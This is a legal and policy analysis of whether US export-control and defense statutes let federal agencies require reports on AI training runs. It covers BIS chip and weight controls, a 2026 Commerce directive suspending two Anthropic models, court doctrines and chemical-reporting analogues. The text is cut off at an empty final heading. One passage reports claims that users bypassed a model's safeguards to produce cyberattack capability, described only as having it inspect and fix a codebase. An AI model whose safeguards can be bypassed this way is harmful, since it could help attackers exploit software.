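Reports and records attach to each kind of conduct differently:

| Conduct | What the company must do | What BIS can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Sending an item abroad | Apply for any licence it needs, keep records, and file extra reports on some shipments | The item, the recipient and the stated use |
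| Releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States | Apply for any deemed-export licence it needs and keep records | The technology and the person's nationality |
| Helping with a restricted activity as a US person | Apply for a licence before doing the work and keep records | The customer and the work |

Companies must generally keep their records for five years and produce them if BIS asks. ECRA also lets the Secretary of Commerce require any information necessary to carry out the act, and officials can issue subpoenas. The criminal penalties for willful violations match IEEPA's.

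Under the interim rule on advanced chips that BIS published on November 19, 2026, suppliers now need a licence to send these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. They are exempt if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States, but they must then report to BIS every month. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists the contents of these reports, which include the parties and their parents, the destination, the product, its processing performance and the quantity. A supplier that sent 5,000 chips to an American company's data center in Malaysia would therefore report where the chips went and how fast they are, but not whether anyone planned to train a model on them.

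The same rule restricts foreign data centers that serve companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data center will give such companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 scores 15,832, so 758 of them cross the threshold, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Running at full speed, those chips would need more than four years to perform 10^26 operations. BIS was trying to deny computing power to particular customers, which calls for a much lower threshold than identifying the largest training runs does.

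Suppliers must also obtain information about how the data center checks its customers and be able to give it to BIS, but this rule only requires them to keep the information, not to report it.

### The 2025 control on model weights

BIS first put model weights on its control list in January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, dealt mostly with chips but also created classification 4E091 for weights. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025), the classification covered closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private, trained with 10^26 or more operations. A developer needed a licence to send those weights anywhere in the world unless an exception applied. BIS would presume approval for 18 allies and partners, such as Britain, Japan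 and Germany, and denial for nearly everywhere else.

BIS did not control open weights, which anyone can download. The EAR generally exclude published information, and licensing could hardly undo the spread of a file already on thousands of computers. BIS also exempted closed models less capable than the best open one. Somewhat perversely, a developer needed a licence to share controlled weights with one laboratory in India but not to publish them for the whole world.

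The rule extended to some models that foreigners trained abroad. Under a provision reproduced in BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule*, weights in the new classification could fall under American jurisdiction if a plant outside the United States (in effect, a data center) produced them with certain controlled American equipment, such as advanced chips.

A developer had to count its training operations to know whether the control applied, as it would have under the 2024 proposal for quarterly reports, but the Diffusion Rule did not require it to send BIS the total. The developer in the earlier example finished its run of 1.24 × 10^26 operations on July 30. If it wanted to put a copy of the weights on a server in Brazil in September, it would have applied for a licence around then. If it kept the weights in Virginia and let Brazilian customers use the model over the internet, it would have had nothing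 to file.

The rule did impose reporting duties on operators that BIS authorized to build large data centers abroad, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). Those reports were a condition of getting the chips, so a company that did not want the authorization did not have to report.

On May 13, 2025, two days before most companies had to comply with the Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration announced the rule's rescission in BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). Despite the title, Commerce had only told its staff not to enforce the rule and had not yet repealed it. A year later, GAO found that the rule remained legally in effect and that the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress.

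BIS removed the rule, including classification 4E091, in the November 2026 interim rule. BIS never enforced the control on weights, which was law for about 22 months. The EAR no longer have a classification specifically for the weights of large AI models. Unpublished weights probably still count as technology or software under the EAR, but a developer would usually need a licence only because of the recipient, the use or a specific notice from BIS.

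### Activities of US persons

The provision on US persons is the part of ECRA that looks most like a power over training. The term covers the same people and companies as BIS's 2024 reporting proposal, including Americans abroad and foreigners in the United States. Congress told the President to control what these people do, wherever they are, in relation to a short list:

- nuclear explosive devices;
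- missiles;
- chemical or biological weapons;
- plants that make the precursors of chemical weapons;
- foreign maritime nuclear projects; and
- foreign military, security or intelligence services.

The last item originally covered only military intelligence, and Congress broadened it in late 2022.

BIS's regulation prohibits unlicensed "support" for the weapons on this list and for military-intelligence uses in certain countries. Support includes performing any contract, service or employment that a person knows may assist them. An American engineer in Dubai who helped the Russian military's intelligence service train a model would need a licence even if the chips, the data and the code all came from China.

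BIS has read this provision broadly before. In October 2022 it told US persons they needed a licence to support the production of advanced chips at factories in China. Chip factories are not on the statute's list, so BIS relied on the risk that their products would end up in weapons programs.

When BIS announced that it would drop the Diffusion Rule, it also issued three guidance documents. Kharon, a company that sells data on sanctions and trade risks, saw them as a narrower attempt to limit China's access to chips and models. In one, a policy statement on training AI models, BIS warned that existing controls could apply when someone supplies advanced chips to a foreign cloud provider, when the owner of chips already abroad changes their use, or when a US person supports a training run. In each case, the training had to be for a party headquartered in China, Macau or another embargoed country,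 and the person had to know that the model would serve a weapons or military-intelligence purpose.

The guidance therefore covered the service of training a model, even if the American provided only advice. But it set no compute threshold and required no reports. Under this guidance, an American consultant would need a licence to help a Chinese military-intelligence agency train even a small model, but not to help a Chinese retailer train a very large product-recommendation model. Applicants would have to describe the work to BIS, but most people who know they are helping a hostile intelligence service probably wouldn't apply.

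### The directive to Anthropic

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls against an AI model that was already on sale. Anthropic received a letter that day from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which shared the same underlying model. Fable 5 was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had some safeguards removed and far fewer users, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

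Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get an individual licence before giving either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world. The order covered deemed exports, so it applied to foreigners in the United States and to Anthropic's foreign employees. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's account of the letter, reports that Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties.

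Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, within hours because it needed a license to give foreigners access and had no quick way to sort its customers by nationality.

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which BIS privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The letter takes effect immediately, without public comment. BIS had already used such letters to restrict Nvidia's chip sales to China (HSF Kramer, *License to Model*, 2026). Brian Egan, a former State Department legal adviser, writes in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* that the letters to chip companies usually concern specific customers, and he calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

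Lutnick's letter did not explain the danger. Most of what the public knows about the government's reasons comes from unnamed officials and people with a stake in the dispute. According to reports collected in Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, and senior officials told Dario Amodei that the National Security Agency had verified it. Semafor reported that officials also suspected that a China-linked group had used the model. That account rests on one source, and Anthropic denies that the government ever raised the issue (Hoefer, *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, 2026).

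David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest public defense. He said that the bypass could produce a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused the government's request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the technique as asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said this had revealed a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. It argued that if such a finding justified a recall, no developer could release a new model. Outsiders cannot settle this disagreement because the government has not published the tests.

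The two sides negotiated daily. On June 26, Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, as well as certain trusted organizations and their foreign employees, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. He left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place and reserved the right to change the list of approved organizations at any time. He also wrote, without elaborating, that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Commerce lifted the remaining restrictions on June 30 (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

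The commitment may have given officials more information about Anthropic's future models than a quarterly report would have. But the government got the commitment by bargaining over a product it had effectively shut down, and the commitment created no duty for other developers.

### Whether using a model is an export

Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50, part of ECRA, lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

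The military-intelligence ground has some factual support if, as officials feared, the model could find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. The government could also argue that a ban on users in a few countries would fail because a Russian agent can easily pose as a Canadian customer. That argument supports careful identity checks or a temporary pause, but it does not show that a provision about particular countries allows a licence requirement for every foreigner, including Anthropic's Canadian engineers.

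The emerging-technology ground has firmer support in the text, because section 4817 expressly mentions informing a person that a licence is required as a form of interim control. However, the section refers to technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process with public notice and comment. In a letter of June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether his department had followed the required process and, if not, why it thought it could skip that step. They also asked whether competing models with similar abilities had faced the same tests (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

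A larger problem for both grounds is that ECRA controls exports, reexports and transfers, and a customer who types a question and receives an answer never gets the model. BIS told companies in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software in the cloud was not an export if the provider did not hand over technology or source code. All three opinions were still on its website in 2026. BIS also explained in a 2016 rule that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release of it.

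Commerce's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which someone trains a copy of a model on its answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model's ability, the line between using the model and receiving it is less clear. The essay in Harvard Law Review answers with a comparison to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the EAR do not treat giving a foreign person in the United States the finished program as a deemed export. The comparison works for deemed exports, although sending the program itself abroad can still be an export.

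The government could avoid the question of access by treating the models' answers as the export. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that the EAR define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, such as equipment for cyberattacks. An answer containing such information would leave the country when a foreign customer received it. This theory would support a ban on certain answers, and perhaps a wider ban if Anthropic's filters did not work. But Lutnick's order covered the models as a whole, including their answers about tax returns and poetry, and identified no controlled item that the answers would help to build.

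Rozenshtein thought the framework was at least plausible on its face and that model weights fit it best, so the order applied most clearly to Anthropic's foreign employees with access to the weights. He also pointed out that restricting those employees could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw.

He and the *Harvard Law Review* essay both treat the Diffusion Rule as already gone by June 2026, though it was still in the regulations. If the models had been trained with 10^26 operations or more, Commerce could have cited classification 4E091 as the legal basis for controlling the weights. But it would have had to enforce a rule it had publicly condemned, and the control would not have affected customers, who never receive the weights.

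Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but its customer Legion LegalTech did. The company, which had used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. The restrictions ended a week later, which probably left the court little reason to rule.

Some critics objected to singling out Anthropic as much as to the law. The Cato Institute argued that if such restrictions were legal and necessary, the government should have applied them to other companies' models too. Amodei had written days earlier that the government should be able to block dangerous models, but Anthropic objected that this power should come from a statute with a fair and transparent process. These positions are consistent, though the objection also served Anthropic's interests because the government had just shut down its product.

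In November, BIS took a more careful approach to remote access. It attached the control to chips that had already left the United States and treated a change to a prohibited use as a new transfer of those chips, rather than calling the rental of computing power an export. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) still questions whether ECRA supports every part of the rule. It notes that BIS had lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it explicit power over remote access. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it has not become law. If the rule is challenged in court, BIS will have to explain why it asked Congress for a power it now claims to have already.

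### A model trained and used at home

Suppose an American company trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations in its own data center in Virginia. All its engineers are US citizens or permanent residents, and it offers the model only to citizens and permanent residents in the United States. Nothing leaves the country, no foreign person receives technology, and nobody is knowingly helping a weapons program or a foreign intelligence service. BIS has no reason under ECRA to require a licence, so it receives no application that could tell it about the training run. The November rule does not apply either, because it covers data centers in foreign countries, and chips installed in Virginia have not been exported.

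Most leading developers employ foreign researchers, so if BIS restored a control on weights and applied it to deemed exports, nearly every large developer would need licences for some of its staff. BIS could ask for the size of the training run in each application. This is the closest that ECRA could easily come to a training report, but it would work badly. Companies would file when they gave someone access, which might be long after training began. A company could also avoid filing by keeping foreign staff away from the weights, so the requirement would discourage developers from using foreign researchers.

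BIS might instead look to the provision on US persons, since its regulation on biological weapons covers support for them anywhere in the world. It could claim that training a model able to help design a pathogen is an activity related to such weapons. It could also send a developer an "is informed" letter saying so, which seems less far-fetched after June 2026. But the statute covers activities relating to "specific" weapons, and the regulation's general prohibition depends on what the person knows. A developer of a general model knows only that someone might misuse it one day, and if that were enough, the publisher of a microbiology textbook would need a licence too.

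The best argument for applying the Secretary's power to require information to domestic training is that Congress told the government to identify emerging technologies that need export controls, and officials cannot do that without knowing what American laboratories are building. That might justify asking a few developers a few questions. But the statute lists sources for this work, such as public information, intelligence and advice from technical committees, and compulsory reports from developers are not among them. The list is not exhaustive, so the omission is not conclusive. A standing reporting duty on every developer above a threshold, whether or not it planned to export anything, would be much less closely connected to exports than any of BIS's current reporting requirements.

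A duty to report exports would also miss training runs that officials would want to know about, while covering many transactions unrelated to training. A developer could finish the largest run in the country without reporting it to BIS, as long as the weights stayed in the United States. But a distributor that sent a few dozen advanced chips to an American bank's Singapore office would have to report them by the first business day of the next month.

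## How courts would read these statutes

Until June 2024, BIS could have defended a broad reading of any of these statutes by arguing that the text was ambiguous and the agency's reading was reasonable. That argument often won under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984). The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so judges would now decide for themselves whether section 705 covers AI training runs.

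### What Loper Bright changed

*Loper Bright* was a dispute about who pays for collecting information. Federal law lets the government put observers on fishing boats to record the catch. The National Marine Fisheries Service decided that it could also make the owners of some herring boats pay for the observers, at an estimated cost of up to $710 a day, though the statute did not clearly settle the point. Chief Justice Roberts wrote for the Court that the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 law on how agencies make rules and how courts review them, requires judges to decide questions of law independently. Judges must find the best reading of an unclear statute and can no longer accept an agency's reading just because it is reasonable.

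Chief Justice Roberts's opinion in Loper Bright preserved two principles that could help the government defend AI reporting requirements. A judge may still find an agency's interpretation persuasive, especially if the agency adopted it soon after Congress passed the statute and has kept it since. Congress can also give an agency discretion by telling it to define a term or by using flexible words such as "appropriate". The judge then decides how far that discretion extends and checks that the agency reasoned properly within it.

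The phrase "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" in section 705 is some of the plainest discretionary language Congress uses. A judge would still decide what counts as administering the DPA and what belongs in a study of the industrial base. Within those limits, BIS would decide how much information it needs. BIS could therefore choose almost freely between quarterly and annual reports, but a judge would decide whether a study of defense capacity can include tests of whether an AI model helps with biological weapons. BIS's decades of industry surveys only partly help its case, because it did not use section 705 for AI training until January 2024.

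IEEPA lets the President issue regulations "prescribing definitions", and *Loper Bright* preserved express grants of this kind. The President could probably use this power to define a reportable training run, but could not use it to remove the statute's requirement of a foreign interest. The Fifth Circuit took a similar approach in its Tornado Cash ruling, five months after *Loper Bright*, deciding for itself what counts as property despite the Treasury's broad definition.

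*Loper Bright* helps a challenger much less under ECRA. It interprets the APA, and Congress exempted ECRA from the APA's provisions on judicial review.

A company might also argue that Congress cannot constitutionally give officials this much discretion. That argument has little chance after the U.S. Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), which upheld a law letting the Federal Communications Commission decide how much phone companies pay to subsidize service. Congress only has to supply an "intelligible principle" to guide the officials. According to Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, the Court is losing interest in a stricter rule, probably because the end of *Chevron* and the rise of the major questions doctrine have already addressed the concern behind it.

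### The major questions doctrine

Under the major questions doctrine, the government can lose even when its reading of a statute would ordinarily be good enough. The leading case is *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Clean Air Act told the Environmental Protection Agency to base its limits for power plants on the "best system of emission reduction". The agency had understood this to mean equipment and practices at each plant, but in 2015 it decided that the "system" could include moving electricity generation from coal to gas, wind and solar. The Court accepted that the word could have this meaning, but it did not believe Congress had used it to let the agency decide the country's whole energy mix, and it held that the agency needed clear authorization to do so.

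The Court applied the same reasoning to a workplace safety law, which the government had used to require vaccination or regular testing for 84 million workers, and to a power to "waive or modify" student aid rules, which President Biden had used to cancel $430 billion of debt.

The doctrine comes into play when the executive claims a power of vast economic or political significance. Justice Kavanaugh, dissenting in the Supreme Court's tariff case, drew four considerations from the earlier decisions for judging whether Congress had clearly granted such a power:

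- whether the executive has suddenly found the power in an old and generally worded statute;
- how officials read the statute before;
- whether the power fits the agency's usual work; and
- whether the government relies on cryptic words or a minor provision.

It also counts against the government if Congress has repeatedly declined to pass a law granting the same power.

The justices disagree about how clearly Congress must authorize an agency's action under the major questions doctrine. Justice Gorsuch treats the doctrine as a rule that protects Congress's lawmaking power, and he looks for specific statutory language. Justice Barrett sees it as only a way of reading text in context, so she would accept less explicit evidence of authorization. Justice Kagan, joined by Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, would abandon the doctrine.

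Six justices still accept some version of the major questions doctrine. Only Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett used it against the tariffs, but Kavanaugh wrote in the same case that he remains a strong proponent, and Thomas and Alito joined his opinion. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) argues that the doctrine looks more tenuous because only three justices used it, which seems overstated for domestic cases. For AI reporting, the most important disagreement is over whether the doctrine applies to national security and foreign affairs. *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources* (Del Terzo, 2026) calls the doctrine's future far from settled.

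### National security and foreign affairs

In a solo concurrence in *Consumers' Research*, Kavanaugh wrote that the Court had never applied the major questions doctrine in national security or foreign policy. In his view, Congress usually means to give the President room to respond to changing threats, and it says so when it wants to restrict him. The President also has some constitutional powers of his own in these areas. Kavanaugh repeated the foreign affairs argument in his tariff dissent, which Thomas and Alito joined. A contributor to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a blog by law professors, thinks he was right.

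Roberts rejected the exception for tariffs, reasoning that the Constitution gives the peacetime tariff power to Congress alone. He also rejected an exception for emergency statutes, but left open how to treat "other powers that implicate foreign affairs".

Gorsuch proposed a narrower exception, under which the doctrine might apply with less force where the President has his own constitutional authority over the subject, as he does over the armed forces. A foreign policy purpose would not be enough. Gorsuch noted that the Court had applied the doctrine to climate change and the COVID-19 pandemic, which were also global problems.

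For an AI reporting duty, a lot depends on how the justices classify it. If all nine who decided the tariff case regarded it as a foreign affairs or security measure, at most three of them would be likely to apply the doctrine. If they regarded it as ordinary domestic regulation, there could be six. (Thomas and Alito have joined Kavanaugh only on foreign affairs, so their votes on a security measure aimed at American companies are harder to predict.)

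A duty on cloud providers to report foreign customers is easy to classify as foreign affairs. Section 705 is harder to classify because it belongs to a defense statute, but the duty would fall on American companies training models at home. Under Gorsuch's test, the government would have to show that the President has some power of his own over those companies, and Justice Jackson's opinion in the steel seizure case is a serious obstacle. He wrote that being commander in chief of the army and navy does not make the President commander in chief of the country's industries. Kavanaugh's test is more favorable to the government because he was prepared to accept significant domestic effects, though neither justice was considering a reporting duty.

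### Whether a report can be a major question

The government's best argument against applying the major questions doctrine is that a duty to report costs very little and does not prohibit anything. The Supreme Court's best-known major questions cases all concerned measures that changed what people could do or moved enormous sums of money. BIS estimated that its 2024 proposal would require 5,000 hours of work a year, which would cost $2.5 million even at $500 an hour. The eviction ban that the Court struck down in 2021 was estimated to cost nearly $50 billion, about 20,000 times as much.

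A challenger would say that courts should look at everything an agency's reading would allow, not just its first use. In the eviction case, the Court asked whether the health agency's reading of the law would also let it order free grocery deliveries. In the tariff case, Roberts considered the power to tax any product from any country at any rate. BIS's loose reading of section 705 would likewise give it a broad power, even if each report costs little.

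The political side of the test favors the government less than the economic side does. AI regulation is a prominent national issue, and members of Congress have introduced bills that would require reports. In *West Virginia*, the Court noted that Congress had considered and rejected measures similar to the agency's, but Congress has not voted on most of the AI bills, which is much weaker evidence than a rejection.

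When the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a rule in 2024 requiring public companies to disclose climate risks, states and business groups argued that the rule was climate policy presented as disclosure. The commission stopped defending the rule in March 2025. Critics of AI reporting requirements could similarly argue that officials want the reports as a first step towards controlling AI training.

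The major questions argument is much stronger against controls on AI development than against reporting requirements. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that, under the major questions doctrine, agencies will need new legislation before they can operate an approval system for AI models. That is probably right, since an agency that can refuse permission to train or release a model holds power over a whole industry. A duty to report the size of a training run probably isn't a major question, and a judge worried about licensing could wait to rule on it until an agency tried to impose it.

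The novelty of the government's claim would still be a problem even before justices who reject the major questions doctrine. In the tariff case, Justice Kagan did not use the doctrine, but she treated the lack of earlier tariffs under IEEPA as ordinary evidence of what the statute means. A company could make the same argument against reporting requirements for AI training.

### The three statutes under both tests

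Section 705 does fairly well under the four considerations if BIS asks about computing clusters and the size of training runs, because the text expressly mentions reports and BIS routinely surveys industry. Requiring reports on dangerous model abilities does worse, because BIS had little history of judging safety tests and the DPA is mainly about supply.

The tariff ruling helps the government here. In 1976 the Court let the President charge fees on imported oil under a trade law that allowed him to take whatever action "he deems necessary". The 2026 majority distinguished that law from IEEPA partly because IEEPA "does not contain such sweeping, discretion-conferring language". Section 705 has language of this kind. H.R. 7688 would remove that language, so the government could no longer make this comparison and would lose much of its argument under *Loper Bright*.

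IEEPA is the safest basis for requiring reports on foreign customers because it expressly provides for reports, although it lacks such a broad discretion clause. The reporting provision does not help when no foreigner has an interest in the transaction. Using ECRA to require reports from developers who export nothing would put a power meant for gathering information about exports to a different use, and the major questions considerations would all count against it.

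| | Section 705 | IEEPA | ECRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the text leaves to officials | How much information is "necessary or appropriate" | Definitions, and the details of reports | What information they need to run export controls |
| Limit that a judge would enforce | Link to the DPA or to industry's ability to support defense | A foreign interest in the property | Link to exports or to restricted activities |
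| Risk from the major questions doctrine | Low for clusters and run size, higher for safety tests | Low for foreign customers | High for a general duty on domestic training |
| Ordinary judicial review | Yes | Yes, when an agency carries out the order | Mostly excluded |
| Likely result for a domestic run above 10^26 operations | Basic facts probably allowed, broad safety reports doubtful | No power without a foreign interest | Probably beyond the act, but hard to challenge |

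### Who could sue, and when

The APA generally allows challenges only to final agency action, so no one could have successfully challenged the 2024 proposal itself. If BIS issued a final rule, a developer above the threshold could sue without first breaking it. The developer would have standing, the personal stake that federal courts require, because filing reports takes staff time. Congress exempted DPA regulations from the APA's rulemaking procedures but not from its provisions on judicial review.

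The developer would have six years to sue. In *Corner Post v. Board of Governors* (2024), the Supreme Court held that this period starts when the rule injures the company that is suing. A startup that first trained a model above 10^26 operations in 2034 could still challenge a rule that BIS issued in 2027.

A trade association can sue on behalf of its members, which would let a developer challenge a rule without publicly opposing the Commerce Department itself. But the association normally has to identify at least one member that the rule affects, and so few developers are above the threshold that they would have little anonymity. People who want the reports have even less recourse in court. All three statutes allow the government to demand information but do not require it to, so a judge would not order BIS to start collecting reports.

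A one-time survey is harder to challenge than a rule. A company could sue, arguing that the survey is final agency action because refusing to answer is a crime, or it could refuse and raise its objections when the government asks a court to enforce a subpoena. The government's burden at that stage is low. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court said that an agency's demand for reports is valid if the inquiry is within its authority, the demand is not too vague and the information is reasonably relevant. A developer would have to focus on arguing that the inquiry is outside the agency's authority.

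Under IEEPA, a cloud provider could sue the agency that enforced the reporting duty, as TikTok did over the 2020 restrictions, but it would be much less likely to overturn the emergency declaration. In the tariff case, the government argued that nobody could challenge the declarations in court, and the justices decided the case without resolving that question.

ECRA protects the government from lawsuits far more. Congress exempted functions under the act from the APA's judicial review provisions, so a company generally can't use the APA to argue that BIS acted unreasonably or misread the statute. It can still bring constitutional claims or argue that BIS plainly exceeded its powers. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile maker argued that BIS had exceeded its powers by restricting exports to it over human rights abuses. The federal appeals court in Washington applied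 a very demanding standard and ruled against the company. The Supreme Court has since compared such claims to a Hail Mary pass because they rarely succeed. Legion LegalTech would have faced the same problem with its statutory claim over Anthropic's Fable 5 model.

A company could challenge a reporting requirement by refusing to report and contesting the penalty. BIS has to offer it a formal hearing before imposing a civil fine, and a criminal defendant can argue that the act does not cover the conduct. But few executives would want to take that risk, because willful violations carry prison terms. Although ECRA is a poor basis for a general duty to report domestic training, a government that used it anyway might therefore never have to defend it on the merits.

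No court appears to have ruled on AI training reports under section 705, IEEPA or ECRA. A ruling would most likely come from a suit over a final BIS rule.

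## Other federal laws that compel technical information

American companies have filed compulsory technical reports on other subjects for decades, though no court has ruled on a federal demand for AI training reports. Five regimes show how reporting duties work, and officials could use two of them on AI developers today.

### Industrial-base surveys

Under section 705 of the DPA, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) surveys industries it has chosen to study. In a 2019 document, BIS counted more than 60 of these surveys since 1986. It renewed its standing clearance for them in 2025. *National Security and Critical Technology Assessments of the U.S. Industrial Base* lists the surveys carried out since the previous renewal, including a "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Assessment" and surveys on flu vaccines and drug ingredients. Although Trump had revoked Biden's order by the time of the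 2025 renewal, BIS still recorded the AI survey as an ordinary use of section 705.

The 2024 proposal for quarterly AI reports departed far from BIS's normal practice. According to the same document, BIS expects a company to spend 8 to 14 hours on an ordinary survey. The AI reports would have averaged about 333 hours a year for each of 15 companies. An ordinary survey usually covers three past years and one future year, has few open-ended questions, and leads to a report within 12 to 18 months of another agency's request. BIS's cost estimate assumes four full-time employees working on at most three assessments at a time. Four people could tabulate the dates and sizes of a dozen companies' training runs, but they would struggle to judge the companies' tests of whether their models could help with biological weapons.

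On November 16, 2026, BIS and the Defense Department began surveying about 500 companies in additive manufacturing, the industrial form of 3D printing. Newsroom America's *Pentagon and Commerce Launch National Survey to Tear Down Additive Manufacturing Barriers* (2026) reports that the questions cover capital spending, machine use, software and supplies of metal powder. The departments want to know why qualifying printed parts for military use is so expensive and slow, and will use the answers to set purchasing policy and choose investments. Section 705 plainly covers that purpose, but if the DPA lapses on December 11, many of the answers may arrive during the lapse.

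*The Pentagon and Commerce Department Solicit AM Data Nationwide*, an article on the trade site 3DPrint.com, expected most companies to answer the request for data because they depend on Pentagon business. It expected some to do so nervously, since Commerce officials had been accused of overlooking transfers of American technology to China.

In January 2024, the same month as its AI survey, BIS also began a survey on older types of semiconductors, collecting data from 97 companies that put these chips in their products and from 22 chip suppliers. According to its *Public Report on the Use of Mature-Node Semiconductors*, 44% of the product makers could not tell whether their products contained chips from Chinese-owned factories. Their suppliers often treated that information as confidential or did not pass it on. An AI developer knows the size of its own training run, but a cloud provider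 required to report its customers' runs would often lack the information it needed, as these companies did. BIS does not appear to have published findings from the AI survey.

Congress can also order a specific survey by statute. Section 9904 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2021 required one on microelectronics, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) request for clearance. About 200 organizations took part, covering nearly all chip sales in the United States, and BIS released its report in December 2023. Because Congress had ordered the survey, there was little room to argue that BIS exceeded its authority by conducting it.

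### Chemical reporting

Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) in 1976. Section 8, reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Reporting and retention of information*, contains several duties that resemble the ones people have proposed for AI:

- Manufacturers report what chemicals they make, how much, and for what uses. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can also require reports from companies that only propose to make a chemical.
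- They submit lists and copies of health and safety studies, much as an AI developer might submit red-team results.
- They keep records of alleged harm, for 30 years if it concerns employees' health.
- They must tell EPA immediately if they learn of information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a chemical poses a substantial risk.

A company must notify EPA of a substantial risk even if EPA has not asked, and no threshold applies. For routine reporting, it only has to supply what it knows or can reasonably find out.

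Routine chemical reports are due to EPA every four years. A manufacturer or importer must generally file if it handled at least 25,000 pounds of a chemical at one site in any year since the last main reporting year, according to EPA's *Basic Information about Chemical Data Reporting*. The threshold is 2,500 pounds for some chemicals that EPA has already acted on. EPA publishes much of the data, and the next filing period runs from June to September 2028. This cycle suits chemicals that factories make for decades, but AI developers can plan, finish and replace several models in four years.

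Companies that break the act's reporting rules face civil penalties of up to $37,500 a day before inflation adjustments, and knowing and willful violations are crimes. In 2005 DuPont agreed to pay $10.25 million in penalties to settle EPA's claims that it had withheld information about PFOA, a chemical used to make nonstick coatings. EPA said the company had known since 1981 that the chemical could pass from a pregnant worker to her fetus. The main weakness of any duty to report bad news, as this case shows, is that the agency may take decades to discover that a company withheld it.

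EPA has had much less success with a newer duty covering all PFAS, the family of long-lasting chemicals that includes PFOA. In December 2019, Congress ordered it to write a rule by January 1, 2023, requiring anyone who had made PFAS since 2011 to report on each year. EPA finished the rule in October 2023 and then postponed the reports three times. It said the 2025 delay would give it time to develop and test its reporting software. Clifford Chance's *EPA Further Delays TSCA PFAS Reporting Rule* (2026) gives January 31, 2027 as the latest start date under the current schedule, more than seven years after Congress acted. EPA also proposed exempting imported products, PFAS in tiny concentrations and several other categories.

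EPA (2024) extended that year's deadline for routine reports from September 30 to November 22 because its filing tool did not properly record companies' reasons for keeping a chemical's identity confidential. BIS had planned to receive the first AI notifications by email.

### Chemical weapons declarations

The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty that took effect in 1997, requires governments to declare industrial activity involving certain chemicals. The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 requires American companies to report this activity to the government. BIS runs the reporting system for industry.

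The thresholds depend on how dangerous the chemical is. A facility must file a declaration if it makes more than 100 grams a year of chemicals such as nerve agents, 30 metric tons of a common industrial chemical that has been used as a weapon, such as phosgene, or 200 metric tons of ordinary organic chemicals. Companies report the past year's activity and, for the listed chemicals, their plans for the next year. In 2024, BIS proposed a very similar requirement for AI, with reports on large training runs and a forecast for the next six months.

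International inspectors can visit declared plants. If a company refuses a routine inspection, the government can get a warrant. Obstructing an inspection carries a penalty of up to $25,000, and failing to file a report carries one of up to $5,000. A knowing violation can bring up to a year in prison.

American companies filed their first declarations in 2000, about three years late, because Congress and then the Commerce Department took so long to write the rules. The system has since become routine, partly because the treaty specifies what the declarations must contain and other governments expect to receive them. No such treaty exists for AI reporting.

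### Crashes of automated vehicles

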